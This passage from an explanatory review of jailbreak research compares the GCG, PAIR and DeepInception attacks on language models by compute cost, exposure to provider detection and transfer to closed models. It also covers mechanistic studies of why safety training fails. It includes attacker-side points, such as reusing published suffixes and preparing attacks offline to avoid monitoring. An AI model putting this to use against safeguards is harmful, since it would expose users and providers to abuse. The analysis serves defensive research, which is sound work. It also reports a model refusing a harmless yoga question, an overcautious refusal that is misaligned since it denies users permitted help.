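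Running times also depend heavily on the setup. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that 500 steps of GCG took about 12 hours on two A100s.

Reusing a suffix reduces the computation GCG needs per request. Zou and colleagues fitted suffixes to 25 requests and tested them on 388. Testing every candidate suffix on all 25 requests takes up to 6.4 million evaluations per model, and fewer in practice because the program adds the requests gradually. Searching separately for each of the 388 requests would take 99 million evaluations.

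An attacker can also skip the preparation by copying a published GCG suffix instead of running the search, or by copying DeepInception's template instead of writing one.

A reusable suffix may not need 500 steps. *AnchorRep* (2026), a defence paper, tests 15 GCG suffixes on requests not used in the search. High-loss suffixes, which look like failures by GCG's own measure, worked 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for low-loss suffixes. In another test on Mistral-7B, suffixes from only ten steps worked 30% of the time. The paper attributes these results to long searches fitting the suffix too closely to its original request. Fifteen suffixes are a small sample, but Zou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in transfer between models, where success rose during the first half of a search and then began to fall.

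### Counting floating-point operations

Seconds and dollars change with hardware and prices, so Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attack's cost in FLOPs. They use a standard approximation for a forward pass:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

The factor of 2 covers one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, but Ehghaghi and colleagues count it as three forward passes to allow for GCG's extra work in choosing candidates.

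This example uses a target with 7 billion parameters, a 100-token prompt and a 250-token answer. Both lengths are within the average ranges that Ehghaghi and colleagues report. One forward pass on the prompt takes 2 × 7 billion × 100 = 1.4 trillion FLOPs, or 1.4 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues' version of GCG tests 128 candidates per step, a quarter of the original number. Their version of PAIR uses a 7-billion-parameter attacker model, assumed here to read and write 600 tokens per step.

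| Part of one step | GCG (TFLOPs) | PAIR (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing 128 candidate suffixes | 179.2 | – |
| Computing the gradient | 4.2 | – |
| Writing a new prompt with the attacker model | – | 8.4 |
| Writing the target's answer | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 186.9 | 11.9 |

One step of GCG therefore takes about 16 times as much computation as one step of PAIR, and nearly all of GCG's computation is for testing candidates. A GCG search on this target with the original 512 candidates and 500 steps would take about 360,000 TFLOPs, compared with about 1,070 for a PAIR search that used all 90 prompts.

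Fitting a universal suffix to 25 requests could take up to 9 million TFLOPs, about as much computation as 8,400 full PAIR searches. Judged by computation alone, the suffix is therefore worthwhile only for someone with thousands of requests or for a large group of people who share it.

The example leaves out the judge, which Ehghaghi and colleagues include in their formula for every step. They report that its input averages roughly 2,000 tokens. At that length, their 8-billion-parameter judge would need 32 TFLOPs per step. Some of their published totals for a whole attack are lower than that, so the judge must have used less compute.

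FLOP counts also leave out GCG's need for 72 GB of GPU memory and who pays for the computation, both of which matter to an attacker. When the target is a closed service, the provider runs the target model and the attacker pays the provider's price.

### How the cost grows with the size of the model

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR and randomly chosen handmade templates for at most ten steps on each of 200 HarmBench requests. They found the lowest step limit at which each attack succeeded on at least half the requests, and reported the average computation per request up to that limit. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba.

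| Target model | GCG (TFLOPs) | PAIR (TFLOPs) | Handmade templates (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

The cost of GCG grew 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 2.5-fold for PAIR and 2.8-fold for the templates. The ratios on JailbreakBench were nearly the same, although the two benchmarks share some requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model is well protected against expensive attacks such as GCG but almost as vulnerable as a small one to cheap attacks.

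Much of this difference comes from measuring attack effort in computation. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so testing a suffix on it takes about 15 times as much computation even if the model is no harder to jailbreak.

The templates' compute grew less because much of it doesn't depend on the target. A 250-token answer from the 0.5B model takes only about 0.25 TFLOPs, so most of the templates' 8.2 TFLOPs on that model must come from the judge, which was the same for every target. An attacker who reads the answers wouldn't need a judge.

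The success rates after ten steps are better evidence that larger models are harder to attack with GCG. Between the smallest model and the largest, GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, while PAIR's fell only from 99% to 97% and the templates' from 99% to 94%.

Even so, ten steps are very few for GCG. With 128 candidates per step, they allow at most 1,280 evaluations, or 0.5% of the original 256,000. Going by the worked example, 399.7 TFLOPs is enough for only about two steps. Some attacks probably succeeded without any optimisation, because the first prompt in each search contains only a placeholder suffix. On a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 without safety training, GCG reached 50% success with 59.3 TFLOPs, less than a third of the compute needed for one full step.

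The ten-step limit also affects the highest costs in the study. For Qwen3-4B, Ehghaghi and colleagues list the cost of 50% success with GCG as infinite because GCG had succeeded on only 36% of requests when the search stopped. A longer search might have reached 50%.

The computation needed also varied with the subject of the request. On one safety-trained model, the templates needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% success on harassment requests as on cybercrime requests.

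The study didn't include DeepInception. The handmade templates are the closest substitute, since they also need no gradient or second model. By the same formula, generating a 500-token story with a 7-billion-parameter target would take 7 TFLOPs. If DeepInception's template worked 32% of the time, as it did on Vicuna-7B in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmarking study, each success would take about 22 TFLOPs on average. This rough estimate suggests that DeepInception needs negligible computation. Xu and colleagues say that, in general, readable black-box attacks need fewer queries than token searches and less computation for each candidate, so many more people can use them.

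### Messages that the provider can see

The number of messages an attack sends to a closed service may matter more than the computation it uses. *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, by Rohan Menon and Chih-Hong Cheng, treats every call to the target model as a chance for the provider to notice the attack and intervene.

Suppose a service detects each jailbreak attempt with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. An attacker who sends 24 messages, about PAIR's average per success on GPT-4, has a 38% chance of being caught (1 − 0.98^24), and one who sends 90 has an 84% chance. An attacker who prepares a GCG suffix on another model and sends it once has a 2% chance, however long the search took.

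A gibberish suffix or a well-known template may be much easier to detect than one of PAIR's prompts, so an attacker who sends one message isn't necessarily less likely to be caught than one who sends several.

Menon and Cheng propose a cost-adjusted success rate. Each failed attack scores 0, and each success scores

1 − c × (K / N)²

where K is the number of calls after the first, N is the maximum number allowed and c sets the size of the penalty. They chose c = 0.2, so a success always scores between 0.8 and 1. For example, a success after 10 of 20 possible extra calls scores 0.95. The adjusted rate is the average score over all requests. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting it together with the ordinary success rate.

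| Target model | GCG, success rate | GCG, adjusted | PAIR, success rate | PAIR, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54.0% | 45.3% | 17.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | 53.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% | 48.0% |

PAIR loses 20% of its score on every model, the largest possible penalty. Menon and Cheng explain that PAIR ran for all 20 allowed iterations in their experiments. PAIR normally stops at its first success, so these scores don't show how quickly it succeeds. PAP, the persuasion attack, uses a single message and receives no penalty.

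GCG's penalty depends on when the search found its best suffix. The three scores match what GCG would get if every successful suffix had appeared at about step 220 of 250. Menon and Cheng say that GCG can often find its best suffix early, but their results suggest that successful searches rarely did.

A more basic problem is that the metric counts GCG's steps as calls that a provider could monitor, although in a white-box attack they run on the attacker's own copy of the model. If the aim is to measure exposure to detection, a suffix prepared elsewhere should have K = 0 and no penalty. The metric also divides the number of calls by each attack's own limit, so the 20th PAIR iteration and the 250th GCG step carry the same penalty. A plain count of messages to the protected service would be a better way to compare the two attacks' exposure.

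### Transfer to the closed models of 2023

Zou and colleagues searched for GCG suffixes on several open models at once to make them more likely to transfer to other models. They made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, and a third using two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model. They tested the suffixes on 388 AdvBench behaviours.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
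|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Ensemble | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The ensemble rate counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes works, including three short ones and a long one made by joining them. It shows what an attacker could achieve with up to four messages, and the rates for individual suffixes are much lower. PaLM-2 was at a further disadvantage because its answers varied at random, so Zou and colleagues checked eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. The paper's overview gives GPT-4's rate as 53.6%, not the 46.9% reported elsewhere in the paper.

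The high rates surprised Zou and colleagues, who suggest that the suffixes worked well on GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. In another comparison, suffixes made on Llama models trained on Claude's answers had the highest average success across a group of black-box models. This supports the idea that the source model's training matters, but an average over several targets can't show whether resemblance to a particular target was the reason.

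One of the researchers reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them to work.

### Lower rates in the PAIR paper

Chao and colleagues tested transfer in a different way. They took prompts that had already succeeded on one model and tried them on others.

| Attack and original target | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | Gemini-Pro |
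|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, from Vicuna | 52% | 27% | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| PAIR, from GPT-4 | 65% | – | 2% | 0% | 44% |
| GCG, from Vicuna | 57% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The percentages are shares of the prompts that worked on the original target. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88 of the 100 requests and GCG on 56, so PAIR's 27% on GPT-4 is about 24 of the original 100 requests, and GCG's 4% is about two.

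PAIR's success rate when attacking GPT-4 directly was 48%. An attacker who prepared the prompts on Vicuna would have succeeded about half as often, but would have sent GPT-4 only one message per prompt. Transfer therefore gives PAIR some of the protection from detection that a GCG suffix has.

PAIR's prompts transfer better than GCG's, except to GPT-3.5, where GCG did slightly better. Chao and colleagues think PAIR has the advantage because its prompts use ordinary language, which exploits weaknesses that many models share.

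GCG's 4% success rate on GPT-4 is far below the 46.9% in the original paper, but the two studies differed in many ways. Zou and colleagues tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4, while Chao and colleagues tested one from January 2024. OpenAI had seen the GCG results before publication and had time to respond. Zou and colleagues also searched for suffixes using 25 requests and several models, then tried four of them, which gave the attack four chances to succeed. The two studies used different requests and judges as well. Llama Guard misses about half of all jailbreaks, but that can't explain the gap by itself, especially since GCG scored 57% on GPT-3.5 with the same judge.

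### How universal the suffixes are

Later work casts doubt on how widely GCG suffixes transfer. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* reports that a suffix made on Vicuna-7B worked well on that model but much worse on others. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* finds inconsistent transfer among 13 open models. Models trained on people's preferences between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak this way, while models trained only on example answers were much less robust.

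Transfer can fail even between two versions of the same model. *Snare* (2026), a paper about a defence, reports that suffixes transferred much less well between a model and a version of it adapted with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If the detective-novel publisher has fine-tuned the freely downloadable model that its website uses, a suffix that a reader finds on the original may not work on the website.

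Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested transfer, using Qwen3-8B as a stand-in for a closed model. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so further computation within the ten-step limit didn't help.

Their paper is inconsistent about which model the suffixes came from. The description of the experiment lists Tulu3-8B-DPO as the source, but the results, tables and figures all list Qwen2.5-0.5B. The small Qwen model is more likely, because the reported success per TFLOP is about five times GCG's figure for a direct attack on Tulu3-8B-DPO, despite a much lower success rate. That makes sense only if the search used very little compute.

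If so, the 15% describes transfer from a small model to a larger one by the same developer, after a very short search. That is probably easier than transfer to another company's model, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested GCG strings made on Qwen3-4B against seven other models, counting only cases where the original attack had worked. Success rates were mostly between about 22% and 36% on other Qwen models but below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for strings made to work on many tasks.

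These attacks hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those for jailbreaks. But the difference between model families is large and comes from a single experiment.

Studies of harmful requests also show weak transfer to newer closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes an improved version of GCG that, like the original, fits one suffix to 25 requests on Vicuna-7B. The suffix had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two generations of Gemini Flash. GPT-3.5 therefore seems unusually vulnerable, and a high success rate on it is weak evidence that an attack works on other closed models.

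*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) tests GCG and PAIR as baselines on two later OpenAI models. On GPT-4.1, transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 31.3% of requests and PAIR on 41.0%, compared with 16.3% for the same requests without an attack. On GPT-5, all three rates were 0%. The paper attributes low success on GPT-5 mainly to a separate filter that blocked answers the model had begun to write. However, the error message it reproduces identifies the prompt as the problem, so the filter may have stopped some requests earlier. Either way, the 0% rates are for the whole service and don't show how well GPT-5 itself resists the attacks.

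*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence about why transfer succeeds or fails, relating it to a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusals. Suffixes that pushed the activity further from this pattern were more likely to transfer. Requests that matched the pattern closely were harder to jailbreak, and rewording requests to match it more or less closely changed the success rate as predicted. Different models may therefore share part of the mechanism that suffixes exploit. But the relationship wasn't reliable for every pair of models, and the study found no statistically significant effects for transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2.

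The best recent transfer results come from trying many suffixes. Language models trained on large collections of successful GCG suffixes can write new ones without another gradient search. With 100 suffixes per request, the generator in *SALSA* (2026) succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and an older generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, succeeded on 98%. AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on only 22% for GPT-4o, where its success depended strongly on which models had supplied its training suffixes. Generating each new suffix takes very little compute, but an attacker may have to send the target up to 100 messages per request, slightly more than PAIR's limit of 90.

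## What the attacks show about safety training

GCG, PAIR and DeepInception may exploit the same fault in safety training or different ones. If they exploit different ones, repairing one fault may not stop all three attacks.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which appeared a few weeks before GCG, proposed two explanations for jailbreaks. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose a reader tells the detective-novel assistant to begin its answer enthusiastically. The instruction is harmless, so the assistant will probably follow it. Refusals rarely follow enthusiasm in its training text, so the assistant may well go on to name the culprit.

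The second explanation, "mismatched generalisation", is that pre-training covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way to encode text as letters and digits, but its safety training probably included few requests in that form. The model could therefore follow an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. For some attacks, they also tested a version with the supposed cause removed. Dictating an agreeable opening worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4, while dictating "Hello!" worked on 6%. Forbidding the usual words of a refusal worked on 25%, and reversing those rules worked on none. The first difference is seven requests against two and could be chance, but the second is harder to explain that way. Base64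 worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% to GPT-3.5, which usually failed to understand the prompt. A more capable model can therefore be vulnerable to attacks that a weaker one can't follow.

These tests measured only behaviour. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data and describe their confirmation as indirect. Later, *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reported some internal signs of competition in an open model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. It examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A jailbreak succeeded more often when certain heads that seem to support refusal were disabled, and less often when certain others that seem to support continuing the text were disabled.

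Both explanations fit all three attacks to some degree:

- **GCG** looks for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely, so it exploits the model's tendency to continue as it began. The suffix is also gibberish, which safety training probably didn't cover.
- **PAIR** gives the model reasons to help, such as an expert's endorsement, and so strengthens one objective against another. It also keeps trying new wordings until one falls outside what the model learned to refuse.
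- **DeepInception** gives the model a long list of harmless-looking instructions to follow, in a form that few safety examples are likely to have had.

Almost any successful jailbreak can be attributed to either mismatched generalisation or competing objectives, which is a weakness of these explanations. They do, however, predict different results from further training. If the cause is mismatched generalisation, adding the kind of safety examples that were missing should help. If it is competing objectives, Wei and colleagues expect the problem to persist, because more data would not resolve the conflict between the things developers train the model to do.

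By this test, DeepInception looks more like a failure of generalisation, because additional safety training stopped it from working on a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in Ma and colleagues' experiment. But one of their puzzle attacks still often worked, so the training was only a partial fix. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers a related hypothesis, that attacks a model resists individually may work in combination because the combination is less like what the model saw in safety training.

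### Safety training in the first few tokens

GCG's search targets only the opening of an answer, which is often enough to jailbreak a model. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this works because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model writes and leaves the rest of its behaviour much the same.

The detective-novel assistant shows how this could work. Suppose that before safety training it agrees to name the culprit 90% of the time, and that when it agrees, it names the culprit 90% of the time. Training then lowers the chance of agreement to 0.1% and changes nothing else.

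| Situation | Chance of agreeing | Chance of naming the culprit after agreeing | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| After shallow safety training | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| Shallow training, with a suffix that restores agreement | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Deeper training, with the same suffix | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

In ordinary tests, the assistant with shallow training would look almost perfectly safe.

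Qi and colleagues first tested whether a few opening words could make a model appear safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pre-trained version of Llama-2, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with an apology and "I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening lowered the rate for the pre-trained Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal is seldom followed by help.

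Next, the researchers took harmful answers and compared the probabilities that the pre-trained and chat models gave to each possible next token. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all tokens v of p_chat(v) × log(p_chat(v) / p_pre-trained(v))

Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models by measuring the KL divergence between their next-token predictions, which is 0 when the two models agree exactly. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence on harmful answers was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the models are trained. People who write sample answers don't naturally begin with harmful instructions and then change their minds. In training by reward, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering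 from one.

The strongest test was to change the depth of the training and measure the effect on the attacks. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal often interrupts a harmful answer. They then attacked the original and fine-tuned models with GCG and with prefilling, where the attacker writes the first words of the answer.

| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
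|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG on the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The prefilling attacks almost stopped working, as expected under this explanation. GCG's success rate fell by about 70% on one set of requests but by only half on the other. Shallow training therefore accounts for much of GCG's success on this model, but the suffix must do more than produce an agreeable opening. Some of the remaining successes may also come from suffixes that GCG found against the retrained model.

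The original model's protection also extended beyond its first words. After 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of its continuations didn't count as harmful. Safety training commonly produces shallow protection, but it doesn't have to, because the depth depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training order with a standard method on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, the staged order suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method.

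### A direction for refusal

Other researchers looked for refusal in a model's internal activity. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged this activity over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

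r = average activity for harmful requests − average activity for harmless requests

They calculated r at several layers and token positions and kept the version that best controlled refusal. To remove this direction from the activity x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The operation leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged.

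Arditi and colleagues tried this on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on most other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a general knowledge exam without it and 79.9% with it. Refusal in these models was therefore fairly separate from the knowledge needed to answer.

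Removing the refusal direction didn't always stop the model from refusing. On HarmBench, the altered Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without its standard system prompt, but only 22.6% with it.

Later studies found more than one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients instead of subtracting averages to search for directions that control refusal. They found several that work independently of one another, and cone-shaped regions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, yet pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing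 harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

Removing one direction can still disable most refusals, so these findings do not overturn Arditi and colleagues' central experiment. But a single direction is a simplified measure of refusal, because a jailbreak may work without changing it and a model may still refuse by other means after losing it.

### How a suffix blocks refusal

In the models these studies used, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A GCG suffix comes after the request, so it can't change how the model processes the request itself. It can only affect the processing of the suffix, the chat markers that follow the user's message, and the answer.

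Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix that worked on the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with that suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last token before the answer, activity along the refusal direction stayed high with the random suffixes but fell nearly to the level of harmless requests with the adversarial one. The eight attention heads that contributed most to this direction shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix.

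Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that one suffix on one model is limited evidence. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied 1,200 GCG suffixes made for Gemma2-2B and checked their main results on two other models. They traced the effect to the chat markers between the user's message and the answer. When they blocked information from the suffix from reaching these markers, almost every jailbreak failed. They also copied the attention activity at the markers from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

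These results also help explain why deeper training didn't stop GCG altogether. GCG's search optimizes only for the opening phrase, but it finds suffixes that also weaken refusal in the rest of the answer. When Ben-Tov and colleagues prefilled an agreeable opening, so that the suffix no longer had to produce one, GCG suffixes still made harmful answers more likely than a row of exclamation marks did. For most of the suffixes, blocking the path from suffix to markers still defeated most of these prefilled attacks.

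Each of these suffixes came from a search on one request, yet most worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests in the study, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. The more requests a suffix worked on, the more it dominated the activity at the last marker, and the request's own contribution nearly disappeared. Zou and colleagues' universal suffixes may work on unrelated requests because a suffix that dominates this activity doesn't need to match the request's subject.

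### Whether PAIR and DeepInception hide a request's purpose

PAIR and DeepInception use ordinary language, and a common explanation for their success is that models learn to recognise the usual form of harmful requests rather than their purpose. Li and colleagues similarly said that DeepInception's fiction conceals the attacker's intent.

The clearest behavioural evidence comes from Claude v1.3, which seems to have learned to refuse a style of prompt. It resisted every role-play attack in Wei and colleagues' tests, and they cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. But it also refused a harmless request placed in the same role-play prompts, while at least one of the other attacks worked on each of the 32 harmful requests. Luo and Han similarly found that GPT-4o was less likely to answer prompts using well-known personas than plain requests.

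When a disguised request succeeds, the model may have processed it as harmless, or its activations may have registered the harm without producing a refusal. The model's behaviour alone can't show which happened. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that these are different failures, and identifies a harmfulness direction in the model's activations that is distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether it judged the instructions harmful.

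*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B for prompts that had succeeded as jailbreaks, and found similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B. The jailbreaks included PAIR and the DAN persona, but not GCG or DeepInception.

| Prompt | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Strong |
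| DAN persona | Strong | Suppressed |
| Harmless request | Weak | Weak |

This supports the idea that PAIR hides the purpose of a request. The attacker model rewrites the request itself, and the result no longer registers as harmful. PAIR's rewriting sometimes drifts towards a milder request, but this probably doesn't explain most of the effect, because once the target model began to answer, its activity resembled that for openly harmful answers.

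The strong refusal signal for PAIR is harder to explain, because these prompts succeeded. It also conflicts with Chua and colleagues' more general statement that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Refusal may require both signals, or the measured direction may capture only part of what controls refusal. The table comes from one late layer, although the researchers report similar patterns in neighbouring layers.

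The persona result suggests a different failure, in which the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested this on three model families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. For the detective-novel assistant, such a pair might be "Who committed the murder?" and "Who investigated the murder?" They then placed both requests inside four role-play prompts they had written, based on earlier attacks that used personas and fictional scenes.

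Let d be the average difference in activity between the harmful and harmless requests when asked plainly, and d′ the difference inside the role-play. The share of the original difference that remains is

share = (d′ · d) / |d|²

A share near 1 means the role-play left the difference along that direction intact, and a share near 0 means the role-play removed it. When role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the difference stayed strong at the request's own tokens but shrank at the markers just before the answer. Adding the missing difference back at the markers restored refusals, which is stronger evidence than a correlation, though other parts of the model may also contribute.

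Chowdhury and colleagues also tested all eight combinations of including or omitting the persona, the scene and the closing instructions. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with the others. Li and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in DeepInception, where a scene alone had little effect but the full template had much more.

DeepInception also resembles these prompts in that its template surrounds the attacker's request without rewriting it, so the fiction may not hide the purpose at all. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' plot of Qwen3-8B's activity, where a group of older attacks including DeepInception lay fairly close to plain harmful requests. But nobody seems to have run Chowdhury and colleagues' measurements on the DeepInception template, so the explanation for that attack is based on behaviour and on its similarity to other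 role-play.

### Later training stages and safety reinforcement learning

If the attacks exploit different weaknesses, then training should affect them differently. Ehghaghi and colleagues, whose method of counting computation appeared in the section on cost, tested Tulu 3 at four points in its training. The model's developers released a version after each stage:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** teaches the model to imitate sample answers.
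- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely.
- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

The researchers also compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version given further reinforcement learning for safety. The table shows success rates on 200 HarmBench requests after at most ten steps. The templates come from Wei and colleagues' study and include personas, instructions to begin the response with set words, and Base64 encoding. The comparison did not include DeepInception.

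| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Handmade templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 before fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 after RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Tulu 3 resisted all three attacks best after supervised fine-tuning. DPO undid part of that gain, especially against PAIR, and RLVR mainly made the templates more effective. The final version, which most people would use, was the easiest of the three fine-tuned versions to jailbreak.

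Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO overfitted to a fixed set of preferences that included too few attacks, and that RLVR's all-or-nothing rewards gave less weight to careful refusals. They didn't test either idea. Competing objectives would be another explanation if the later stages made Tulu 3 follow instructions more faithfully, since the templates depend on that. The earlier version may also have refused more requests of every kind, which would lower attack success rates just as better judgement would. One model's history doesn't show that preference training weakens safety in general, especially since the effect of that training depends on which preferences the developers include.

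The Qwen3 result is more surprising because the extra safety training lowered PAIR's success rate by 23 percentage points but raised GCG's by 31. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to SafeRL's training, which used attacks in natural language and nothing like the strings GCG produces.

This explains why SafeRL might not resist GCG any better than the original model, but not why it is so much worse. If the training simply hadn't covered gibberish, GCG's success rate should have stayed near 36%. Something in the training must have made the model easier to push towards a harmful answer. SafeRL may open its answers in a more cooperative tone, which would bring them closer to GCG's target phrase, but the study doesn't test this.

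The results for PAIR don't fit the explanation neatly either. With only a few attempts, PAIR did better against SafeRL than against the original Qwen3-4B, although natural-language training should have helped from the first attempt. SafeRL became more resistant than the original only as the number of attempts grew. The templates' final success rates were nearly the same against both models. When Ehghaghi and colleagues took computation into account, SafeRL was easier to attack with the templates than the original was on cybercrime and other illegal activities.

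The GCG searches also ran for only ten steps, so the rise from 36% to 67% may partly reflect how SafeRL responds to a request followed by a little nonsense, rather than how it would fare against a full search. The difference is too large and too consistent across ten repeated runs to be chance, but it comes from one pair of models. A longer search on both would show whether it lasts.

### Which weaknesses the attacks have in common

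Jailbreaks may exploit a shared weakness in how models attend to the harmful request. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured how much attention the request receives just before the model writes its first token, relative to when the request is sent alone. During a GCG search on Gemma2-9B, the median fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. The suffix had 60 tokens throughout, so its length doesn't explain the fall. Attention also fell under AutoDAN, which refines a readable jailbreak template, and under an attack that fills the prompt with sample conversations.

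*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) similarly finds that the attention heads most important for safety in Llama-2 had less influence under several jailbreaks. But Hu and colleagues didn't trace attention under PAIR or DeepInception. For the readable attacks, they replaced parts of finished prompts with the letter "x", and attention returned to the request. Any meaningful text might draw attention away from a request, so this doesn't prove that the loss of attention causes the jailbreak.

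There is better evidence that models rarely stop a harmful answer once they have begun it. Chua and colleagues found that both the harmfulness and refusal signals were strong during the first 32 tokens of answers obtained with PAIR and DAN, yet the models kept answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signs of harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, especially when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and measure the model's activity there. Models therefore often have the information needed to stop, but their training seldom taught them to act on it partway through an answer. GCG exploits this deliberately through its target phrase, while PAIR and role-play benefit from it without aiming for a particular opening.

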